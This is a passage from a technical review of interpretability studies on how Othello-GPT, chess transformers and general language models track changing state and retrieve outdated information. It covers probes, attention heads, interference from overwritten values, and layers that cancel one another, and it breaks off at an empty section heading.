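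Passes could disrupt many discs at once. After a pass, heads that distinguish the players by odd and even positions read the wrong player's earlier moves, so they swap the labels on those moves, though the colours they retrieve may still be current. To predict the next move, the model must also work out that the opponent had no legal move, which requires a fairly complete representation of the board. It gets this right 98.67% of the time, so it must detect most passes somehow. Errors caused by passes should tend to be moves that only the other player could make.

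Training data has the largest measured effect. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on random games and on championship games, so a lack of layers can't explain why the championship model's error rate is about 500 times the other's. Championship players choose strong moves, and their games show only a small part of what the rules allow. As Cao and colleagues summarise it, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) found that the championship model does not treat identical boards as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when the experimenters replace even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games does not have these problems.

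Retrieving outdated states could also make the model represent identical boards differently, since two games can reach the same board with different histories of captures. But the championship model may fail just because it learned which moves tend to follow which openings. Its failures aren't direct evidence for the conjecture unless someone finds the outdated disc colours in its activations.

### Detecting illegal moves is not tracing them

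No published study appears to have traced an individual illegal move by Othello-GPT to an outdated board state. Cao and colleagues come closest in subject, because they look for signs of illegal moves in the model's activations. They measure how far the residual stream after the sixth layer moves from one position to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2,$$

and compare this step length with its average in legal games at the same point. The detector gives a high score when steps become shorter than usual from the suspect move onwards, averaging over four steps before that point and four from it.

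The detector scores a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It works best on moves that flank nothing (76%) and worst on moves to occupied tiles (60%). Running it on sparse autoencoder features instead of the raw residual stream raises the overall figure to about 75%. At the threshold that best balances missed illegal moves against false alarms, it still flags more than a third of legal moves.

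The researchers created the illegal moves in this test by taking legal games, replacing one move with an illegal one, and keeping all the later moves. The detector therefore picks up how the model responds to an impossible move in its input, which may differ from what happens when the model is about to produce one. The detector also needs several later moves before it can give a score, and a short step doesn't indicate which disc was wrong or which head supplied the colour.

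### How one could test the conjecture

A direct test of whether outdated disc colours cause illegal predictions would start from the model's errors. Running the 8-layer model on 20,000 random games should produce about 120 to 680 illegal top predictions, depending on which published error rate is right. For each one, the experimenter would check whether changing a single disc back to an earlier colour makes the move legal, and whether the probe decodes that earlier colour from the last layers. Errors that fail either check would need another explanation.

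The next step is to find out where the wrong colour came from, using direct attribution split further by head and source position. With $d$ as the probe's direction for that tile, pointing from "yours" to "mine", and leaving aside constant terms and layer normalisation, the probe's value at position $i$ is

$$d \cdot x_i^{L} = d \cdot x_i^{0} + \sum_{l,h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{l,h}\, d \cdot W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h} x_j^{l} + \sum_l d \cdot \text{MLP}_i^{l}.$$

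Each term in the double sum is what one head in one layer copied from one earlier position. A term is outdated if it comes from a position before the disc last changed colour and pushes towards the old colour. If a term from a later position pushes towards the wrong colour, that position needs the same analysis, because it may itself have copied the outdated colour.

The experimenter would then remove the outdated terms, recompute the layers above, and check whether the illegal move disappears. As a control, they would remove terms of the same size that push in the same direction but come from partly computed boards. This control is necessary because removing either kind of term fixes the answer in the failing vote. A successful repair would therefore show that the outdated terms contributed to the error, but not that they were its only cause.

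Comparing these errors with correct cases is just as important, because if the conjecture is right, the model retrieves outdated colours all the time, and finding them before an illegal move proves little. The correct cases should involve the same tile, a similar point in the game and a similar time since the last flip. The best matches would be pairs of games that reach the same board through different move orders, where the model errs in only one. The legal moves are then the same, and only the history differs. The conjecture predicts that outdated terms are present in both games, but that the correcting terms outweigh them only in the game without the error. If the balance is the same in both games, or if the model still makes the illegal move after the outdated terms are removed, the error has another cause.

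An MLP may need the old colour to recognise a capture, as may have happened with the disc on D3, so removing the colour too early could prevent the flip it was meant to help. The experimenter should therefore remove it only from the input to the layers after that MLP. If training with dropout left redundancy in the model, that redundancy could also hide the effect of removing a term that had contributed to the error.

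### Pieces on squares they have left

Outdated states are simpler to look for in chess, because pieces leave their squares. A model that retrieves an old position might move a knight from a square the knight has already left. In Othello, a filled tile stays filled, so the same kind of error affects only a disc's colour.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 chess games between people, with each move written as a pair of squares, such as g1f3. During training, they added the letter for the type of piece to some of the moves. They could then test where the model places a piece by giving it a game followed by a piece's letter and checking which square it predicted next.

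With the full training set, the model named a square with a movable piece of the right type 100% of the time when that type actually moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. With 15,000 games, these figures fell to 91.3% and 89.3%, or about 87 and 107 wrong answers on the 1,000 test positions. The published results don't include how many of these wrong answers were squares that the piece had left.

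In another task, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) gives the model a starting square and has it predict where the piece goes. The starting square always has a piece on it, so this task can't show whether the model still represents a piece on a square that is now empty, but it can reveal other outdated information. The paper sorts illegal answers by cause: the move is impossible for any piece, impossible for the piece on that square, blocked by another piece, or illegal only because of the state of the king.

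If the model makes a move that is impossible for the piece on the square, it could be using an outdated representation of that square. For example, it might move a rook diagonally because a bishop used to stand there. Similarly, a move that passes through another piece could come from a representation of the line before that piece arrived. But the same errors would occur if the model had never represented the piece at all or had learned the rules badly, and the error categories don't distinguish between these causes.

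Other studies of chess models do not answer the question either. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) counts illegal moves by type of piece and finds the lowest rate for pawns and a much higher one for bishops. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar found that 20 of the 144 attention heads in the model from Toshniwal and colleagues follow the past moves of one player, much as in Othello-GPT. The model could therefore retrieve old positions in a similar way. Davis and Sukthankar report that it regularly plays thirty full moves before suggesting an illegal one, but they do not analyse what goes wrong then.

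*Hallucinations on the Board*, a 2026 study of chess commentary by general language models, found that open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares. Its error categories do not distinguish squares where the piece used to stand from squares where it never stood.

In the chess models, at least, a lack of training games was a much bigger problem than a lack of layers. Going from 15,000 to 200,000 games raised the share of legal destination squares from 74.0% to 97.7%. Doubling the number of layers to 24, in a model that was also wider, raised it only to 98.2% with the large training set and lowered it to 67.8% with the small one.

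Old information is also useful to these models on balance. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the last 50 tokens (about 25 single moves), the share of legal destinations fell from 92.9% to 86.0% for a model trained on 50,000 games. A piece that hasn't moved for a long time is still where an early part of the record puts it, so a model that ignored early tokens to avoid outdated information would lose track of that piece.

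The experiment with piece letters could directly test whether the model gives outdated squares. After the moves e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4 and h7h6, White's knights are on f3 and b1. If the model is given the letter for a knight and answers "g1", it has named the square that one of them left on White's second move. Researchers could count such answers among the poorly trained model's roughly 200 errors and compare the count with how often a random wrong square would be one that such a piece had left. This would take little more than rerunning the published test.

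## How do language models handle facts that have changed?

General language models encounter outdated facts in ordinary text because an early sentence stays in the context after a later one changes what it describes. A common test of how models handle this is the box task, which Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve operations. Each operation puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves one to another box.

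Suppose a text says that the apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1, then that a watch is put into Box 1 and the apple is moved there too. If the text ends with "Box 1 contains the", the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple. The statement that the apple is in Box 0 is now outdated, but the model can still attend to it.

A model could keep an updated record of every box as it reads, much as Othello-GPT represents the whole board after every move. Or it could leave the old statements as they are until the question comes, then look up and adjust the information about the relevant box. The second method saves work on boxes that no question mentions, but it leaves very little computation for working out what has changed.

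### No running inventory

Tang and colleagues looked for an updated record in CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained on code, and in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the", just before the model names an object. One set of probes predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. Another predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so they scored the probes only on those that do.

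In CodeLlama, the probes for the whole set of boxes scored below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A third set of probes, which detected whether the text had mentioned an object, also did well. At that point, the model seems to have a list of the objects in the text, but the list isn't sorted by box.

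The 0.9 slightly overstates how well the probes work, because most of the objects mentioned are in other boxes and a probe that always answered "no" would often be right. The probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of their positive answers were correct. Similar probes at the end of each operation did much worse. For the box that had just changed, they found 29% of its objects, and 13% of their positive answers were correct. The model seems to put together the information about a box's contents only after the question has named that box.

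Tang and colleagues found no evidence that either model replays the operations at that last moment, one after another in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents would be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but their probes for the earlier contents showed no such order. They conclude that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel, unlike the models trained on shuffles, which combined longer and longer stretches of the sequence from layer to layer.

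There are two reasons for caution. First, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form, as the first linear probes of the Othello board did. Second, the models were bad at the task in this experiment, and a model that does it well might do it differently. With no worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama listed exactly the right objects in 5% of cases after one operation on the queried box (13% excluding empty boxes), and Llama did so in 29%. Two worked examples raised Llama to 91%, but the researchers ran their probes without any.

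### Adding an object

When an operation puts a new object into a box, nothing earlier becomes false, so the model only has to find one more statement. Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama does this by replacing the outputs of attention heads with those from a text about other objects. They found a chain of four groups of heads:

1. At the box number in the statement, early heads read the statement and record where its object comes in the order of the text.
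2. At the box number in the question, heads in the middle layers read from the earlier mention of the same number.
3. At the final "the", other heads pick up that place in the order.
4. Later heads read the object at that place and make the model more likely to name it.

The model processes the initial list of contents with a similar chain of heads. The last two steps use many of the same heads in both chains, but the first two mostly use different ones. The first group can still replace its counterpart in the other chain with little loss, so the two groups probably do the same job.

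### A removal that ignores the box

Removing an object is harder to handle because the text still contains the old statement that the object is in the box. The model has to avoid naming that object, which the chain above would otherwise retrieve.

Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for an object with and without a sentence saying it had been removed. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text. The researchers think this is because the sentence makes every object mentioned seem more relevant. The removed object's score rose much less than the others, so it fell in the ranking, which is enough to keep it out of the answer. It also fell, but by less, when the removal was from a different box than the one in the question.

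They proposed that the model puts a "remove tag" on a removed object's token, which later makes the model less likely to name that object. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the tag would be on "jar". To find it, they trained a probe for each of the 700 box-object pairs to classify whether the object was never in the box, is in it, or has been removed from it. The probes could do this from the object's token and, more accurately, from the box number.

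The researchers then took 100 texts that the model had completed correctly, erased the directions that the probes had used, one layer and one token at a time, and let the model complete the texts again. Erasing the signal on the object in an early layer brought the jar back into the answer and left the other objects in place. Changing the signal on the box number had no effect on the jar, whether they erased it at one layer, erased it across many layers, or pushed it towards "is in the box". So the model represents which box the object left, but it doesn't seem to use that information when it answers.

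A tag on the object works in the standard task because no two boxes hold the same kind of object. Once an object leaves its box, it isn't in any other box unless the text moves it there. The tag on the object also lasts better than one on the box number. As the number of operations grows, probes on the box number become less accurate, while probes on the object stay about as accurate.

However, the tag is permanent, because later text can't change the residual stream at an earlier token. Tang and colleagues also found that the model doesn't keep a running list of its tags, since they could not decode earlier removals from later sentences with probes. The model's answer therefore depends on how it weighs the tag when it reaches the question.

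### Three ways to fool the tag

If the tag doesn't depend on the box, we would expect the model to leave out objects that are still there. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where this would happen and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object. They then deleted the tag in the cases where it did. The repair figures below give the share of those cases in which the model then included the object, for the layer that worked best.

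| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B suppressed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B suppressed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. The text removes "the hat" from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
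| Object put back | The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0. | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The wrong-box result is the easiest to dispute because Box 0 never held a hat, so a human reader might decide that the writer meant Box 3. The two-pill example is a fairer test because the text is consistent and has only one right answer. Llama still leaves out the remaining pill in about a quarter of cases.

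Only the peach example involves an outdated state. "The peach has been removed" was true until the text put the peach back, whereas the hat and the second pill never left Box 3. In CodeLlama, the old removal usually outweighs the newer statement, which is the kind of failure that He and colleagues conjectured for Othello. But deleting the tag repairs only 24% of these cases, so the tag can't be the whole cause. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to work out which operation came last, and deleting a tag doesn't help with that.

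Llama makes this mistake in only about 1% of 300 texts, and nobody has shown how it avoids the mistake in the rest. Its repair rate of 50% means very little because it is based on at most four texts.

### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a simpler change in models that handle it well. In one example prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in Box S and Box R are then swapped, and the model has to predict what Box R contains. Google's Gemma2-9B always ranked the right object (here the sock) above the other two.

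Oh and Demberg's account uses binding IDs, abstract labels that link each box to its object. Here the rabbit's pair has ID 0, the sock's has 1 and the toy's has 2. They propose that the model leaves these pairs unchanged after a swap and changes the ID that it looks up. If pairs $i$ and $j$ are swapped, a lookup that starts with $i$ goes to $j$ and vice versa, and other lookups are unaffected. A model that kept an updated state would instead relabel the objects or boxes as soon as it read about the swap.

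A question about Box R starts with ID 0. The swap changes the ID to 1, and the model retrieves the object with ID 1, the sock.

To check this, they patched the residual stream at each token and layer with the one from a slightly different text. Information about the sock affected the answer directly from its first mention, in "Box S contains the sock", whereas information about the two boxes first passed through the sentence about the swap. Patching the full stop after the swap affected mainly the answer about the box in question, while patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect, whichever box the question named. If the model had updated every box by the time it reached the full stop, patching there should have changed all the answers. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

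Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. When they kept 38 of Gemma2-9B's 672 heads and replaced every other head's output with its average, the model still picked the right object 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and with random sets of 38 heads it scored 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. With 40 of its 1,024 heads, Llama-3.1-8B reached 84%, against 99% for the full model. These tests replaced only the outputs of attention heads, so they don't show how much the MLPs contribute.

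One group of these heads seems to act as a pointer, determining where the model reads but not what it finds there. Oh and Demberg tested this by copying only the heads' attention weights from a reordered text into the original. In the reordered text, Box S comes before Box R, so the answer is in the first sentence. With the copied weights, the heads should read the first sentence of the original text, which contains the rabbit. The score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79 logits. As a control, they copied weights from a text with different objects in the same arrangement, where the right answer was an egg. If the heads carried the object itself, this should have raised the score for "egg" substantially, but it rose by only 0.26 logits.

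In Gemma2-9B, shifting the heads' queries towards a different binding ID moved their attention to the other pair, and so did shifting the keys. Shifting both together had almost no effect on where the heads read, as expected if they find a pair by matching IDs. The effects were much weaker in Gemma3-12B. In the two Llama models, shifting the keys mattered far more than shifting the queries, and the two shifts did not cancel out. All four models still seem to redirect the lookup in some way.

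These models, apart from the smallest Llama, answer nearly all of the questions correctly, so poor performance can't explain the lack of an updated record, though it might in the box experiments. But the test includes only one relevant swap, and a model that can redirect one lookup may do something else after twenty swaps.

The outdated sentences also remain useful here. The model finds the sock through "Box S contains the sock", which is no longer true. It has to correct the address; otherwise it would answer "rabbit", an outdated value.

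### Values overwritten many times

Such errors are easy to produce by changing the same fact repeatedly. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of keys and values in which each new value for a key replaced the last, then asked for the latest one. They found a pattern similar to what psychologists call proactive interference, in which earlier learning makes newer information harder to recall. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. As the number of updates grew, they came from much further back, and eventually the models gave values that had never appeared. Telling a model to ignore the earlier values helps only marginally, according to the summary of this work in *Learning to Forget* (2026).

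*Compress and Forget* (2026) used the same kind of test, with 1 to 96 values per attribute, and reports that storing a model's weights at lower precision amplifies the interference. Lower precision may also have affected the box results, since Tang and colleagues measured accuracy with an 8-bit CodeLlama and a 4-bit Llama.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5. They repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as visual art, in mixed order. When each category had three values, the models gave the current one 94% of the time on average. With 300 values per category, this fell to 3%, though the models still gave the first value correctly 25% of the time when asked for it instead. Of the 9,753 wrong answers about current values (which include some from 15 further models), 56.1% were earlier values from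 the same category. Most of the others contained no value, and 0.2% were invented values.

The scores for individual models look less reliable. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's accuracy as an area under a curve, with a maximum of about 188. For current values, Claude 4.5 Opus scores 170.3, GPT-5 scores 99.2 and o1 scores only 22.0. Chattaraj and Raj take o1's low score as a sign that reasoning models are weak at this. But a model would also score 22.0 if it answered perfectly with three values per category and got nothing right with ten or more. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini scores 22.0 too. Such a sudden and complete failure looks more like a problem with the format or length of the answers than like interference. For first values, GPT-5 and o1 tie at 186.4, which is odd because GPT-5 got 38% right at the highest level and o1 got 100%.

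Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *When Context Changes*. They overwrote a single variable and added unrelated lines to control the length of the text. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, made no errors when nothing was overwritten. With 80 lines, its accuracy was 70% when the variable had two old values and 38% when it had eight. In 331 of its 333 errors across all lengths, the model gave an old value of the right variable.

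Stronger models stay accurate when a variable is overwritten more times. GPT-4o got 7 of 50 questions wrong when 64 old values came before the current one. With 256 old values, it answered with an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right, so overwriting one variable many times is no longer enough to make the best models fail.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, did poorly on a more complicated task. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a slot currently held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, though a length limit cut off nine of Opus 4.8's answers. Both got all 40 right when they were given the final contents directly, so they had trouble following the changes rather than understanding the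 question. The task is closer to a chain of captures in Othello than to repeated overwriting, because each move depends on what earlier moves left in the slots. One mistake can therefore produce an answer that was never true of that slot, so these failures aren't clear evidence that the models report old values instead of current ones.

The studies also differ on which old value models return. With two old values, all 54 of Qwen's errors in Guo and colleagues' test returned the more recent one. Chattaraj and Raj found a bias towards the first value in the same situation and describe a general advantage for early information in transformers. But that bias is strongest with three values per category, where errors are rare. With more updates, the wrong answers come from around the middle of the sequence on average, as they would if the models picked old values at random. The evidence for a general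 preference for early values is therefore weak. Wang and Sun's results at low interference also match those of Guo and colleagues.

### Reading from the wrong place

A language model can answer with an outdated value even when its last layer still encodes the current one. Guo and colleagues applied linear probes to that layer, using conversations in which a user changes preferences about food, music or ways of learning. When the model answered with an old value, the probes gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3–6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes trained on the true labels gave the current value a probability about seven percentage points higher when the model answered correctly.

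The problem could then be in which tokens the heads attend to (the QK circuit) or in what they copy from those tokens (the OV circuit). Guo and colleagues separated the two in Pythia-160M, a model small enough to test every head. One head in the model's eighth layer shows the difference.

| Average for the head | Correct answers | Old-value answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score of the current value, minus that of the strongest old value | 1.70 | −0.26 |
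| Share of attention on the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| How strongly the copied information favours the current value | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The attention head copies almost equally well whether the answer is right or wrong. When the answer is wrong, it reads too little from the latest assignment and too much from the old ones. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors in a separate set of examples, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%.

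Qwen's failures seem to come more from the strength of the old values than from any weakness of the new one. Guo and colleagues made a second version of each failed prompt in which the earlier lines assigned the same values to other variables, so the old values no longer competed with the new one. Copying the keys of those earlier lines into the failed run closed 49% of the gap in answer scores between the two versions, while copying the key of the current assignment widened it by 21%.

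They explain the effect of many updates with a simplified one-layer model, in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention that it gets. For a current value with attention score $s_c$ and $k$ old values with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$,

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

Even if the current value's score stays the same, at 2 higher than that of every old value, its share of the attention falls from 88% against one old value to 48% against eight and 10% against 64.

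This resembles the vote over past colours in Othello-GPT, except that a disc has only two colours, so many weak votes for white can add up. Sixty-four old values are usually 64 different answers. In the example, each old value gets less attention than the current one, so the current value would still be the most likely answer. Guo and colleagues had their models always give the most likely answer, so dilution alone can't explain the errors they found. At least one old value has to overtake the current one, as happens in the Pythia head, where the strongest old value scores 0.26 higher on average.

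Text that comes after an update can also lead a model to give the old answer. In Pythia, restoring the right key for the latest assignment fixed 93% of the errors when the question immediately followed the update. It fixed only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. Even a sentence saying that a preference is out of date can make a model more likely to use it. Moving such a sentence closer to the question raised the share of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7% in Qwen, though GPT-4o gave none in either case.

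Guo and colleagues also repaired most errors by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones. Across five models, with the size of the change adjusted to each input, this corrected 2,558 of the 2,848 answers that had given an old value and preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already right. The repair is impractical because a separate program must first identify the current value. It also doesn't prove that misplaced attention caused the errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fixed 395 of 467 errors, even though the old values' share of attention was not measurably higher in wrong answers than in right ones.

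These errors may be less common outside tests built to provoke them. When Guo and colleagues ran 600 problems from the original box task, only 25.9% of the wrong answers matched an earlier state of the box. On BABILong, which hides short stories in long texts, the figure was 1.4%.

### Why Othello-GPT keeps a board

A linear probe can read over 99% of the tiles from Othello-GPT's later layers after any move, but similar probes on CodeLlama locate fewer than a third of the objects. Comparing their results with those from the models trained on shuffles, Tang and colleagues suggest that the wording of the box task is partly responsible. Each operation mentions the affected object by name, so a model can find the answer later without representing every change as it happens. They also cite research suggesting that pretraining doesn't encourage a model to learn information that its immediate task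 doesn't require.

Both points apply to Othello. A move doesn't name the discs it captures, so the model has no earlier statement about a disc, such as the one on D5, to look up. The model also has to predict a legal move at every position, which can depend on discs anywhere on the board. A text about boxes typically includes only one question, about one box. The models trained on shuffles are like Othello-GPT in this respect, because they had to give the full order after every step.

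Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, and the models differ in many other ways, including size and training data. One could train two copies of the same small transformer on box texts, one with questions about every box after each operation and the other with a question about a single box at the end. If Tang and colleagues are right, probes should recover the state of every box from the first model but only that of the queried box from the second. Training another copy on texts whose operations don't name their objects, such as "empty the fullest box", could separate the effect of the wording from that of the questions.

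The two kinds of model also handle outdated information differently. Othello-GPT's heads attend to much the same spread of moves in every game, so other contributions have to outweigh any outdated information. Where Gemma's pointer heads attend depends on the text, so they can skip an outdated statement and leave nothing for a later layer to cancel.

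## Do later layers routinely undo what earlier layers wrote?

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven families of open-weight language models they examined, each layer partly cancels what the layer before it has just written. If He and colleagues are right about Othello-GPT, the model must similarly cancel the outdated disc colours that its attention heads retrieve. Patrawala and Feng's finding makes this more plausible, because it shows that networks learn to write information and then remove it. But nobody has identified the removed information.

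### Opposition between neighbouring layers

A layer's contribution is everything it adds to the residual stream at one token:

$$c^{l} = x^{l+1} - x^{l} = \text{Att}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}.$$

Patrawala and colleagues compared the contributions of neighbouring layers by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(c^{l}, c^{l+1}) = \frac{c^{l} \cdot c^{l+1}}{\lVert c^{l} \rVert\, \lVert c^{l+1} \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was there, the similarity would be zero or positive. Over about 100,000 tokens, mostly from Wikipedia articles, it averaged about −0.2, and for some pairs of layers it was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

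If two layers' contributions have the same length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote. This removal accounts for 4% of the second contribution's squared length, and the other 96% lies in directions orthogonal to the first contribution.

This is still far more opposition than chance would produce. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016. Real contributions vary less than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers' contributions from different tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033. At the same token, the similarities form two groups, one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1. The researchers count any similarity below −0.1 as an instance of what they call the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism.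 "Opposition" is a safer word than "correction", since a layer can cancel information that was neither wrong nor outdated.

The pattern appears in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Models learn it during pretraining. In OLMo 7B there was no consistent opposition after 5% of training. By 21% it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it kept growing and spreading.

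Normalisation does not seem to explain why later layers undo what earlier layers wrote. Most of these models rescale the stream before each attention step and MLP, so a layer has no information about the stream's length and may write too much. If the next layer were correcting for this, it would shrink the whole contribution, but later tests showed that it removes only parts of it. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise differently and still show the pattern.

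Comparing attention and MLPs separately shows which of them do the cancelling.

| Earlier part | Later attention | Later MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | reinforces it | opposes it |
| MLP | opposes it | opposes it |

MLPs oppose both kinds of earlier output, so they probably do most of the undoing. The best Othello example fits this, because an MLP neuron overrode the colour that attention had restored to D3. But both steps happened inside one layer, so a comparison between layers would have combined them into a single contribution and missed the correction.

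### Scaling a layer's contribution

Two layers could oppose each other without the later one depending on the earlier one, for example if both depend on something further back. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of a layer's contribution reached the next layer, from none of it to double the normal amount:

$$x^{l} + (1 + \alpha)\, c^{l}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The opposition changed almost linearly with $\alpha$. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution eliminated the opposition, and in the earlier layers the similarity became positive, meaning the next layer wrote some of the missing content itself. The opposition began to weaken when the contribution exceeded two or three times its normal size (the paper gives both figures).

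So the later layer's output depends on the earlier one's. It is less clear that the later layer responds to that contribution specifically, because it receives only the sum of everything written so far. It might counteract almost any change to the residual stream, and Patrawala and colleagues don't report scaling an unrelated vector for comparison.

### What the next layer removes and what it keeps

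For a closer look, they computed the next layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. If the input changes by a small vector $\Delta$, the layer's contribution changes by about $J\Delta$. What matters here is how much of that response lies along $\Delta$ itself:

$$\Delta \cdot J\Delta = \Delta \cdot \bar{J}\Delta, \qquad \bar{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J + J^{\top}\right).$$

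The eigenvectors of $\bar{J}$ are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. The layer multiplies a change along each direction by $1 + \lambda$, so $\lambda = -1$ removes the change and $\lambda = 0.5$ increases it by half.

They did this for 50 cases with opposition and 50 without, using the fifty directions that carried the largest share of the earlier contribution in each case. In the cases with opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancels some parts of the contribution one for one and strengthens others, rather than weakening everything slightly. In the other cases, the eigenvalues clustered around zero. However, the fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are also negative, so these layers oppose most small changes, whatever their source.

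A two-dimensional example shows how complete removal can produce a similarity of only −0.2. Suppose a layer writes $a = (1, 1)$, and the next layer's Jacobian has eigenvalue −1 for the first direction and 0.5 for the second. Its response is

$$Ja = (-1,\ 0.5), \qquad a + Ja = (0,\ 1.5).$$

The first component is gone and the second is stronger. The similarity between $a$ and the response is −0.32. If the next layer also writes 1.37 units of unrelated content in a third direction, the similarity becomes −0.20, the average in the real models, even though the layer has completely removed half of $a$. Doubling $a$ changes the similarity to −0.27, and removing $a$ changes it to zero.

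An eigenvalue describes how a layer responds to a small change, not what it does to the value already there. Suppose the stream's value $z$ along some direction is currently +1.

| What the next layer does | What it adds | Eigenvalue | +1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the value alone | $0$ | 0 | +1 |
| Erases it | $-z$ | −1 | 0 |
| Overwrites it with −1 | $-1 - z$ | −1 | −1 |
| Reverses its sign | $-2z$ | −2 | −1 |
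| Adds fixed evidence against it | $-2$ | 0 | −1 |

If +1 stands for "D5 is mine" and −1 for "D5 is yours", the last three rows all show corrections of an outdated label, each with a different eigenvalue. The cluster of eigenvalues near −1 fits overwriting, as an ordinary program would do to an old board, but it fits plain erasure equally well. The Jacobian would also miss some real corrections. For example, neuron L1N421 responds to which tiles are filled, not to their colours, so what it writes about a tile's owner belongs in the last row.

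An eigenvalue of −1 can occur when a layer moves information instead of deleting it. If the stream holds $(1, 0)$ and the next layer adds $(-1, 1)$, the result is $(0, 1)$. The first direction is now empty, but its content is in the second.

### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can use more context, removes the ones that don't fit. They call this "propose and reject". In their hypothetical example, the model is processing the last part of the number 1,808,202. One layer writes features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next removes the first two. They present "propose and reject" as a framework for their results and say they did not test it.

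Some of their results do suggest that context matters. A token had about one more opposed pair of layers for every additional 1,000 tokens of context. In Llama, the special token that opens every text, which has no context, showed no opposition. Newlines averaged 12.4 opposed pairs and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6, a difference they attribute to newlines depending more on the surrounding text.

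The differences between tokens are weaker evidence than the published standard errors suggest. The token "Jul" appeared 100 times in 100 texts and had exactly 14 opposed pairs every time. It presumably came from the same date line at the start of each text, in which case the 100 counts amount to a single observation.

If layers do write candidates that the next layer removes, a dictionary feature in one layer's output may be gone one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues think this could be why many features found by sparse autoencoders seem irrelevant to the text in which they are active. They also link it to a result in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). Transcoders learn how an MLP turns its input into its output, while sparse autoencoders only rebuild the output. In one test on Pythia-160M of how accurately written descriptions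 match the features, transcoders scored 85.4% and sparse autoencoders 74.6%. That gap could have many other causes. But the concern that features may be short-lived also applies to He and colleagues' method, since finding an outdated colour in one attention layer's output wouldn't show that the colour lasts long enough to affect a move.

### Is the removed information outdated?

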